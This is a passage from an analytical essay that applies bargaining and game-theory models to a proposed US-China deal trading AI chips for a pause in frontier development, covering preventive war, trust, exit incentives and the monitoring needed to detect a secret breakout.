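Better information would not necessarily help. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they were facing an adversary they would rather fight than satisfy, which brought war closer. Similarly, if inspectors reported exactly how far the follower had advanced, the leading state might decide to leave the deal.

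Powell also describes how a state might take preventive action without any shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. A leading state that had to keep laboratories and data centres ready to restart for decades would face a much milder version of this choice, and might decide that ending the pause would cost less than guarding it.

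### Chips as a source of future bargaining power

Some things that states bargain over make their owner stronger in the next round of bargaining. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this with territory, which is valuable in itself and also improves a state's chances in a war. Chips are similar, since a follower can earn money from them during a pause and train new models on them afterwards.

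Fearon shows that concessions of this kind need not end in war, even though each one strengthens the other side and so invites the next demand. This holds if the states can divide the object as finely as they like and the odds of victory change smoothly with each piece. The conceding state loses some future strength but gains another period of peace with what it still holds, so there is always some demand small enough that it is just willing to accept. The other side also wants to avoid war, so it demands exactly that much.

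These slices can be very thin. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the state making demands gains c(1 − δ)² each period, where c is the cost of war and δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9 and war costs one period's benefits, the state gains 1% of the territory per period. If territory had no effect on power, it could demand 10% at once. The conceding state resists harder when a concession would weaken it later, but it still gives way.

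Peace in this model doesn't protect the state that makes the concessions. In the simplest version it eventually disappears without a fight. What happens more generally depends on how sharply the odds respond to resources when the two sides are nearly equal. One formula that Fearon offers for a state with share x of the resources is

chance of winning = xᵃ / [xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ],

where a measures that sensitivity. If a state's chance of winning the race is proportional to its research speed, Gan's square-root assumption makes a equal to ½. A race in which a small advantage in compute is often decisive might have a = 2. The table applies both values to a leader with 100 units of compute.

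| Follower's compute | Follower's chance if a = ½ | Follower's chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 24% | 1% |
| 50 units | 41% | 20% |
| 100 units | 50% | 50% |

When a is below 1, concessions usually lead to a rough balance and then stop. When it is above 1, an initial imbalance tends to grow until the weaker side has almost nothing. The value of a also affects which chips are dangerous to hand over. At a = ½, the first 40 extra units add 17 points to the follower's chance of winning, and the next 50 add only 9. At a = 2, the first 40 add 19 points and the next 50 add 30, so the last steps before parity matter most. Nobody has measured a for AI, and its value probably depends on how much the winner of a race could do with a short lead.

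Gradual concessions break down when a small concession produces a jump in power. Fearon's examples include mountain passes, rivers and the Golan Heights. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One main reason was that the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In Fearon's model, even a very small jump can cause war if the states care enough about the future.

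Powell thinks this last result is too strong, because it depends on the cost of war becoming trivial for patient states. If war always destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and the conceding state sets the terms, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d). That is 25 percentage points if war destroys 20%. If the dissatisfied state sets the terms, a jump of any size can be enough. A leader that sets the terms can therefore accept bigger jumps than one that has to take the follower's terms.

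A government can divide an ordinary sale of 750,000 chips into hundreds of deliveries, much as it could give up farmland one field at a time. Proposals for instalments rely on this. Chipmaking machines are more dangerous because the one that completes a production line could give the follower a supply of advanced chips that the leader can no longer withhold. Like control of a mountain pass, that ability cannot be handed over in small pieces.

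AI progress may also jump once a state passes a certain level of compute, because models could then take over most AI research. A modest delivery that carried the follower past that level would change the odds far more than the delivery before it. The two sides may not know where that level is, so splitting deliveries into small batches would help less than the theory suggests.

### Negotiating the shift itself

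A rising state that fears preventive action could offer to gain less power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that most models of war let states divide territory or money but not the sources of their strength. In his two-period model, states also negotiate over those sources, so an offer sets both the division of the benefits and each side's military resources for the next period. War never occurs in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state gives up enough capability in the first period that it has no reason to break its word in the second.

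Chadefaux gives examples of states that did something like this. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of the French navy to two thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive response. In 1951, through the European Coal and Steel Community, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could fine violators. Chadefaux admits that the Community was partly an economic cartel, but it also let the German economy grow without letting Germany rearm unnoticed.

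A limit on compute would resemble both arrangements, because it could fix a ratio, as Choiseul did, and would control an input instead of a finished weapon. In the worked example at p = 0.3, the limit would not have to be very tight. If the two states can share the benefits flexibly, holding the follower's eventual chance of winning to 0.48 instead of 0.5 reduces its gain in power to 1.57, just below the surplus of 1.6. With a = ½, and if only compute mattered, the follower could have about 85% of the leader's compute.

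However, a state also gains strength from knowledge, which it cannot hand back. Chadefaux answers this objection by arguing that knowledge counts mainly in combination with material resources, so negotiators can offset a gain in one by reducing the other. That is reasonable for armies, but for AI the reduction could be large. Suppose strength is the product of compute and knowledge, weighted equally. A follower whose knowledge doubled during the pause would have to give up half its compute to stay at the same strength. If knowledge counted twice as much as compute, it would have to give up three quarters. The follower would then have to return many of the chips that attracted it to the deal.

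Destroying a ship is also different from promising not to build one. In Chadefaux's model, a state that concedes capability has less of it when the next period starts. Withholding chips meets that standard. A treaty limit on chips that the follower can make at home is only a promise, and if the follower leaves the treaty, the limit's effect lasts only until it has expanded production.

Chadefaux names several other obstacles. Compute brings wealth as well as strength, and he doubts that China would reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A Chinese government that limited its compute to satisfy Washington would also weaken itself against any third country that had not accepted a limit. Voters and generals may also object. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a naval limitation agreement that many on the right regarded as treason, and an assassin then tried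 to kill him.

Bargaining can also fail when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it then refuses to make sacrifices today for peace later. Chadefaux suspects that autocracies are more patient than democracies, so the worst combination would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. The United States and China are the reverse, a democracy declining relative to a rising autocracy, which is mildly encouraging. But Chadefaux concedes that a government's patience is hard to observe.

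The historical evidence for the theory is hard to interpret because preemptive wars almost never happen. This could mean that the danger is exaggerated. Chadefaux suggests instead that states see the danger coming and restrain themselves, often without formal negotiation. Both explanations predict few wars, so we cannot tell from their rarity which is right.

### If the follower would catch up anyway

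In these theories, the cause of a power shift matters greatly. According to Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a summary of his article with Alexandre Debs, most large and rapid shifts come from a state's own military investments. Peace prevails if rivals can see such an investment perfectly, because the state knows that investing would provoke a preventive war and so does not invest. Large and rapid shifts that come from economic growth can cause war even without uncertainty, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls such shifts exceedingly rare.

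The declining state itself causes the shift in a compute-for-pause deal, so the shift fits neither description. The leader can prevent it without threatening anyone, by keeping its chips and continuing to develop AI. But this preserves the lead only if the follower would have stayed behind without the deal.

In the worked example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning if it refuses the deal. Suppose the follower is catching up on its own, so that this chance is only 60%. At p = 0.3, refusal is then worth 0.7 × (2 + 4.8) = 4.76 to the leader instead of 5.88. The worst outcome of signing, in which the follower catches up and leaves, is still worth 4.2. The leader risks losing 0.56 by signing, instead of 1.68. It should sign if it puts the chance of exit below about 69%, compared with 7% in the original example.

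With the original shares, the follower would still prefer to leave, because it would get 4.2 by leaving and 4 by staying. But the shares could now be changed to 5.7 for the leader and 4.3 for the follower, which would give both more than racing and the follower more than leaving. If the follower were certain to reach parity with or without the deal, the leader would get 4.2 by refusing, the same as in the worst outcome of signing. Any chance that the pause would last would then give the leader a reason to sign.

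Fearon's theory suggests that a leader that expected to lose its advantage might instead race while it still had one, because an unavoidable shift in power tempts a declining state to act early. Suppose rushing restored the leader's 80% chance of winning but made a catastrophe more likely. Rushing would then be better for the leader than an ordinary race only if the risk of catastrophe stayed below about 43%. The leader might take that risk, especially if its own estimate of the risk was low.

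Tighter export controls are a safer form of preventive action, provided they work. If McGuire is right that they could more than double the American lead, the follower may not catch up, and refusing a deal protects a real advantage. Asia Society points to a shrinking gap, which makes a permanent lead look less likely, though the gap might have shrunk faster without controls.

Some of the catch-up also depends on the pause itself. A follower that relies on copying an advancing leader, as in Gan's model, and whose own research is slower, tends to stay behind and catches up only when the leader stops. So even if the follower is keeping pace, the leader should not conclude that it would be overtaken without a deal.

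There is less evidence for an independent shift in compute than in capability. Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite a shortage of chips, but the incomplete roadmap figures for Huawei and Nvidia give no sign that China will soon match American compute by itself. A leader that agreed to wait at an equal ceiling might therefore give up a capability lead it would have lost anyway, but by handing over chips it would give up an advantage it could otherwise have kept.

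## Whether either state would want to leave

A follower that has caught up can race from a better position than before, but it may not want to. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does, because each state ranks racing alone above a pause that both keep. In an assurance game, each state ranks the shared pause first and races only if it expects the other to race. The table ranks each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), as before.

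| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | US 4, China 4 | US 1, China 3 |
| US races | US 3, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather share the stag than leave to catch a rabbit, so nobody wants to abandon a hunt that will succeed. But a hunter may leave because he suspects that someone else will, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too.

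In an assurance game, a follower that reached parity would have no reason to leave unless it thought the leader was about to. But it is hard to tell from a race which game the two states are playing. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* points out that an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing its arms alone. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma, in the assurance game and in deadlock, where a state would rather both raced than both paused. The leader in the worked example has this deadlock preference when the risk of catastrophe is below about 0.29. The two states may also have different preferences, so one might be happy to keep a pause that the other would exploit.

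Officials can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered what would happen if neither did. An American official who asks only whether the United States or China should reach superintelligence first also leaves out the case in which neither reaches it.

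### How much trust a pause needs

Let K be the value to a state of a pause that both keep, A the value of racing alone, N the value when neither pauses, and E the value of being exploited, which means pausing while the other races. If a state believes with probability q that the other will pause, it should pause too when

q ≥ (N − E) / [(K − A) + (N − E)].

If the ranks in the table are treated as amounts, q has to be at least one half.

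*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. The paper examines what follows from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper does not try to show that superintelligence is close.

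On those assumptions, a rival would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories of a superintelligence project before it finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and they would be most likely to lose control during the sudden leap in ability that would make it decisive. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy even if America won the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on their argument and adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. A state that left a pause might face that danger long before it had built a decisive system.

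Katzke and Futerman use example payoffs of 10 if both states hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table seems to reverse the two mixed outcomes, but their argument only works with this order.) The formula gives q ≥ 1/9, so a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that the other will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

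Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it waits, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building gives it a 90% chance of survival and waiting gives it 80%, so it builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build.

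The examples require such different levels of confidence because racing protects a state much more in one than in the other. With the payoffs in the table, a state whose rival is racing gains almost nothing by racing too. In the other example, building first protects the state nine times out of ten. A confident leader is probably closer to the second example and a distant follower to the first, so the leader may need much more reassurance to stay in a pause.

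Fear alone may also not be enough to keep states in a pause. A state could leave to build better tools for cyberattacks or weapons design, and stop well short of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover that case, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. A pause on all frontier development would forbid these tools too, and they may be more tempting than superintelligence because they are less dangerous.

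The danger to democracy also falls mainly on citizens, but leaders would decide whether to leave the pause. A president or Party leadership that expected to control the winning system might see the concentration of power as a benefit.

Fear can also produce a game of Chicken. Jervis explains that if each side would like to race alone but sees a race between both as the worst outcome, each will back down if it is sure the other won't. A state that thinks its rival is more frightened therefore has a reason to leave the pause first. This could happen at the high risks Gan considers, where the leader would rather not restart.

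### What catching up does to the temptation

The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a surprising answer to whether a follower is more likely to leave once it has caught up. Suppose the winner of the race takes everything and the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The paper's formulas then imply that a state will keep a pause that the other is keeping if

C ≥ 5.18 × (1 − w) − 1.

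C is again the harm from a catastrophe, and w is the state's chance of winning if both behave alike.

| State | Chance of winning | Harm needed to keep it in the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, before catching up | 20% | 3.14 |
| Leader, before the follower catches up | 80% | 0.04 |
| Either state at parity | 50% | 1.59 |

Catching up therefore makes the follower easier to keep in the pause and the leader harder to keep. If C is 2, the follower would leave while it was behind but stay once it caught up, which is the opposite of catching up and then leaving. If C is 1, the leader would stay while it was ahead, but both states would want to leave once the follower caught up.

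The reason is that in this model somebody eventually wins even if there is a pause, so a follower with a 50% chance of winning has more to lose by gambling than one with a 20% chance. In the earlier worked example, the follower valued a kept pause at 4 however far it had caught up, so catching up could only make leaving more attractive. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. A Chinese government that resents second place would presumably value a pause at parity more than one that left it behind, but perhaps not by enough to outweigh its better odds of winning a race.

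At parity, a race between the two states also remains stable until C reaches about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, in which either a mutual pause or a race can last once it has begun.

### Enforcing a pause by threatening to restart

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a lasting race can keep both states in a pause if δ, the weight on the next round, is high enough. Keeping the pause is worth K/(1 − δ) in total and leaving is worth A + δN/(1 − δ), so staying is at least as good when

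δ ≥ (A − K) / (A − N).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (A = 4, K = 3 and N = 2), this gives the earlier threshold of one half. A delayed response weakens the threat. If the other state needs three rounds to notice and restart, the state that leaves collects 4 in each of those rounds, and the threshold for δ rises to about 0.79.

A breakout that settles the contest weakens it much more. Let w now be the chance that leaving is decisive, and V what the winner then receives in every later round. The condition becomes

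δ ≥ (A − K) / [A − N − w(V − N)].

Suppose the winner keeps getting 4.

| Chance that a breakout is decisive | Weight on the future needed to stay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | No weight below 1 is enough |

A patient state cares more about later punishment, which normally helps cooperation, but in an AI pause it also cares more about the permanent victory it might win by leaving. Once its chance of winning outright reaches one half, no amount of patience will keep it in the pause.

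Fear of catastrophe can make staying in the pause worthwhile again. If a decisive breakout has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 in every later round, V falls from 4 to 2.8. A δ of 0.63 is then enough to keep the state in the pause, even if the breakout has a 50% chance of being decisive. So when a rival might be unable to retaliate, whether a state stays depends largely on how dangerous it thinks its own victory would be.

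Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that reciprocity works best when states look far ahead, when the stakes are similar from one round to the next, and when each state learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. A pause during which compute accumulates meets the second condition poorly, because leaving in the fifth year could matter far more than leaving in the first. Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into small ones, so that a betrayal at any point does little harm. Negotiators can split chip deliveries this way, but they cannot split a breakout if the side breaking out chooses its size.

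Jervis also argues that cooperation is safest when each state would suffer little if the other cheated but would lose heavily in the long run if cooperation collapsed. A state in this position can wait for clear evidence before it responds. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country was in this position, with enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. A leader with ten times the follower's compute has a similar margin today, but every chip it sells reduces that margin.

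Automatic retaliation could end an AI pause over an accident. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists bluffing, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and problems of control among the things that complicate efforts to slow an arms race. For example, a company might start a forbidden training run without its government's knowledge, and a rival committed to automatic retaliation would then race for good. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* simulates a more careful strategy, in which a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one of its own. Limited responses of this kind reduce the damage from mistakes, but they also weaken the penalty for deliberate cheating.

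### Which signals reveal a sincere partner

Whether a deal is safe therefore depends heavily on the other side's preferences, which it has reason to misrepresent. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can reveal their preferences through costly signals, actions that a trustworthy state will take and an untrustworthy one will not. Such signals are possible if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

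*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. A sincere state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other. For an insincere state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 if the other state exploits it. The states play twice, first for small stakes and then for large ones, and each sees what the other did in the first round before it chooses again. Let α be the first round's stakes as a fraction of the second's, and t the probability that the other state is sincere.

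Suppose sincere states cooperate in the first round and insincere ones do not. An insincere state that cheats at once expects 2αt. If it imitates a sincere state, it expects αt − α(1 − t) in the first round and can then exploit a trusting partner for 2t in the second. Cheating at once is better when α is above 2t. A similar comparison shows that, when t is below one half, a sincere state is willing to take the risk as long as α is below 2t/(1 − 2t). Cooperation therefore identifies a sincere state when

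2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

If t is 0.2, the first round has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. If it is worth less, an insincere state also cooperates so that it will be trusted with more later, and if it is worth more, even a sincere state does not dare to cooperate. There is a workable range however low the trust is, but it narrows as trust falls. At t = 0.1, it runs only from 20% to 25%.

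A follower's signature on a compute-for-pause deal is very weak evidence that it means to stay. The follower receives chips while its rival pauses, so it would sign whether it meant to stay or leave. If it stopped its own frontier training before any chips arrived, that would be slightly stronger evidence, but a patient follower that planned to leave might still accept a few months without training in exchange for a large enough delivery.

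Concessions reveal more about a state's intentions when they reduce its ability to race later. A follower could limit its domestic production of AI chips, or put its new compute where the leader could cut it off. These limits would defeat the purpose of signing for a state that planned to leave, but a state that intended to stay would lose only an option it didn't expect to use. However, refusing such a concession would not prove bad faith. Friedman notes that the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and thinks Chinese leaders might prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that depends on foreigners. They could therefore reject a limit on chip factories even if they intended to stay in the deal.

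The leader can also make cooperation more attractive by increasing the follower's gains from it. Jervis recommends this but adds in a footnote that the benefit must not leave the other side better able to threaten the giver. Trade concessions like those Goldstein and Salib propose could meet that condition, but chips do not.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicted, but people cooperated much less often than it predicted. Even pairs of sincere players often ended up competing. Low initial trust made cooperation significantly harder, although in theory smaller first steps should have overcome that distrust. The players were not governments, but nothing suggests that officials responsible for national security would be more trusting.

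Another difficulty is that a follower gaining power may behave well only until it is strong enough to stop. *The Uncertainty of Decline* describes two ways for a declining state to test this. It can keep up some limited opposition even while the rising state cooperates. Hostile states then gain less by pretending, so they tend to stop, and the cooperation that remains is more credible. Or it can remove a particular constraint and watch what the rising state does. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment makes cooperation informative enough to dissuade a declining state from preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. Schram and Yoder similarly argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that the possibility of limited conflict can help rivals give credible assurances.

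For a compute-for-pause deal, this suggests that Washington should keep most of its export controls in place at first. If China paused anyway, that would reveal more about its intentions than a pause after the controls were lifted. But keeping the controls would give China much less reason to sign.

### A frozen lead or an equal ceiling

The two governments also have to agree on how large a gap in AI the pause should leave between them. A pause that froze the American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment", in Friedman's words. In official Chinese history, technological weakness was one reason foreign powers were able to humiliate the country before 1949, so a Chinese leader would find it hard to sign a treaty that made a technological gap permanent.

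An equal ceiling removes that objection, but the United States would give up its lead and get only the pause in return. A president who signed would have to persuade Congress that the time gained was worth more than the lead.

Bargaining tactics make agreement harder. Jervis warns that a state which stresses how much it gains from cooperation invites the other to ask for a larger share. If American leaders say they are terrified of losing control of AI, Beijing can hold out for an equal ceiling and more chips. If they deny this, Beijing may doubt that they will keep the pause.

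Critics of export controls argue that the controls make a pause less likely because they strengthen Chinese suspicion that any limit on AI is meant to hold China back. They also argue that if the controls work, the United States has more to give up under an equal ceiling, since a two-year lead is harder to surrender than an eight-month one.

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a larger lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks. They think tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage from about tenfold to more than a hundredfold. If Washington also stopped distillation and model theft, they think the capability lead could grow to more than two years. These projections come from advocates of tighter controls, and the largest single gain they quantify, about seven months from countering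 distillation, is based on an industry estimate.

Controls give Washington leverage only if it would relax them in return for a pause. If Beijing expects them to stay whatever it does, it gains nothing by agreeing. Fist and colleagues also want to keep America ahead in the long term for its own sake, and a government that shared that aim would be reluctant to trade the lead away. The leverage may not last, either, because controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Tighter controls probably make China more interested in some deal but make the United States less willing to offer the one China wants.

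### What China and the United States seem to want

China's government has neither endorsed nor clearly ruled out a mutual pause. After the heads of leading American laboratories called for a slowdown in September 2026, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo called instead for "open and inclusive development". He was responding to Dario Amodei's plan, which would have kept the chip restrictions in place. The News International reported that Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Guo's response is therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would react to a deal that offered it chips.

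Chinese officials acknowledge severe risks from AI. China was among the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic harm from the most advanced systems. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating with confidence. That argument supports investing in safety, but also developing AI faster once the safety measures work.

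Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, joined Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But these scientists do not set policy, and Chinese companies are pushing in the other direction. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

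Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that consistently cooperative public statements can reassure a rival, although most scholars dismiss them as cheap talk. China's support for international AI governance may therefore deserve some weight. But a hostile state would not be hiding much by talking about inclusive development, since the phrase does not commit China to a pause.

China may also see no need for a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the United States in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and questions whether a rising and confident power would accept invasive inspections because of an eight-month gap in one technology. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese leaders to change their minds as AI becomes more powerful. Friedman objects that they might fully understand the danger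 and still refuse.

The American public and government view a pause differently. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and two of the paper's authors work there, but a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Employees of AI companies have signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. The administration's statements suggest that it values keeping the American lead more than a pause at equal levels. Scott Bessent, for example, describes the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

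### The leader's temptation

The leader has its own reasons to leave, and some grow stronger as the deal succeeds. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader becomes harder to keep in the pause as the follower catches up. A leader that signed in good faith might therefore want to restart AI development halfway through, while it was still ahead, even if the follower had obeyed every term.

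The leader can also betray the follower without racing. Once the follower has stopped its frontier training, Washington could delay chip deliveries, find new security objections to them, or switch off hosted compute. The follower would then have paused without getting the compute it was promised. It will therefore want the chips before it stops training, while the leader will want the pause to come first.

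American politics adds to the risk that the United States would leave. As Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind their successors, and the United States has left arms agreements before, including when it was the stronger party. Roussel and colleagues cite the four-year presidential cycle as a reason a ruling party might act against the country's long-term interest. A new president would also hear from companies that have idle chips and impatient investors and could promise quick gains from a restart. China's leaders do not face such elections, but they answer to a Party whose priorities can change suddenly, and outsiders would have less notice of a change there than in the United States.

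However, a leader that could restart quickly has less reason to leave first. It can wait to see whether the follower leaves, and a race would expose both states to war and loss of control of AI. The leader is most likely to end the pause when it believes that it is about to lose its advantage and that it could still win a race safely.

Beijing has to take the possibility of American exit as seriously as Washington takes Chinese exit. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that Chinese leaders would hesitate to rely on an American president not to order the destruction of their data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. If a treaty guarded only against Chinese exit, China would have good reason to prepare for an American one by storing chips and keeping its research teams together. American intelligence agencies would then see what they would expect from a follower planning to leave.

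## How growing compute shortens the time to respond

If either state might leave a pause, the other needs to know how long it would have to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates this response window for a pause in which both states keep adding chips. The window shrinks from the first day, even if both states obey every rule and the capability gap never changes. A deal that supplies extra chips shortens it further.

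### How long a follower needs to catch a halted leader

Gan measures capability on a scale where 0 is AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the pause begins, the leader is at 0 and the follower, six months behind, is at −0.0585. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first this adds 0.106 × 0.0585 = 0.0062 a month, while the follower's own research adds about 0.0014. Diffusion therefore initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress, but its share falls as the gap closes.

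The earlier formula for the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader can be written as

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u) months, with u = δG₀/a,

where a is the follower's own research speed, G₀ is the gap at the halt, δ is the monthly share that diffusion closes (not the weight on the future, as in the repeated games), and u compares diffusion with own research. A follower that kept up its original speed would cover the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is the lead as people usually quote it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

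catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

If the follower relies entirely on its own research, this ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. If diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so the same lead lasts about 12 months.

The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would reconcile them. With a four-month lead the answer would be 94%, and with an eight-month lead 58%. Nobody has measured the real share. Gan's model adds an account of how the catch-up time changes as the pause goes on.

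### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays fixed

Gan assumes that each state's compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The follower's potential research speed therefore doubles every year, even while it obeys the pause and does no frontier research. If it starts a secret advance after a year, it is just as far behind as when the pause began but can do its own research twice as fast. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half.

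The last column of this table gives the catch-up times from the full model. The other columns follow from the same inputs.

| Secret advance begins | Own research per month | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, constant research speed | Catch-up time, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0014 | 81% | 15.9 months | 12.0 months |
| After 12 months | 0.0028 | 69% | 10.9 months | 8.61 months |
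| After 24 months | 0.0056 | 52% | 7.0 months | 5.74 months |

The full model gives shorter times because the follower gains compute and better AI models during the catch-up, and both keep speeding up its research.

In Powell's theory, a shift in power appears as a change in what each state could win. The shift is harder to see in a compute-for-pause deal, because a government that compared only the two countries' best models would notice no change over two years, even though its time to respond had fallen by more than half.

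A fixed standard for inspectors would therefore become inadequate. Inspectors who could reliably find a secret advance within ten months would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it, because the follower would then need only 8.61 months.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the follower advances secretly, the leader has to detect the breach within that window. An open exit needs no detection, so a leader that needed four months to restart, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, could still respond to one until roughly month 33. The shrinking window is therefore a much bigger problem for covert breach than for catching up and leaving openly.

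### How much monitoring a pause needs and can afford

To work out whether the two states would keep such a pause, Gan gives each outcome a value. Survival is worth 1 to each state and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

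| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both states race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let m be the rate at which monitoring would detect a secret advance, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A state that cheats gets 1.0 if the other detects it in time and restarts, and 3.2 otherwise. Obeying the pause is at least as good when

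3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so monitoring has to reach at least 0.383/w. When the window halves, the monitoring needed doubles.

The monitoring rate m also has an upper limit, because monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m. Without an agreement, the states race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. A pause adds at most 1.5 to that before monitoring is subtracted, so neither state will accept m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The lower limit, 0.383/w, equals this upper limit when the window w is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each state's payoff by more than the pause adds.

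| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost needed | Most each state will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The time to respond falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, a pause with monitoring can hold, but it isn't guaranteed to, because a race in which neither state trusts the other is also stable throughout.

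The monitoring that Gan requires has only about a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a state gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. But if a rival cheated anyway, the leader would have a 68% chance of finding out too late. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each state would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times its limit. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a breach, and not only to deter it, would need monitoring that cost less than a third as much.

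Several other changes move the date at which the pause stops being sustainable.

| Change to the main case | Last month in which the pause can hold |
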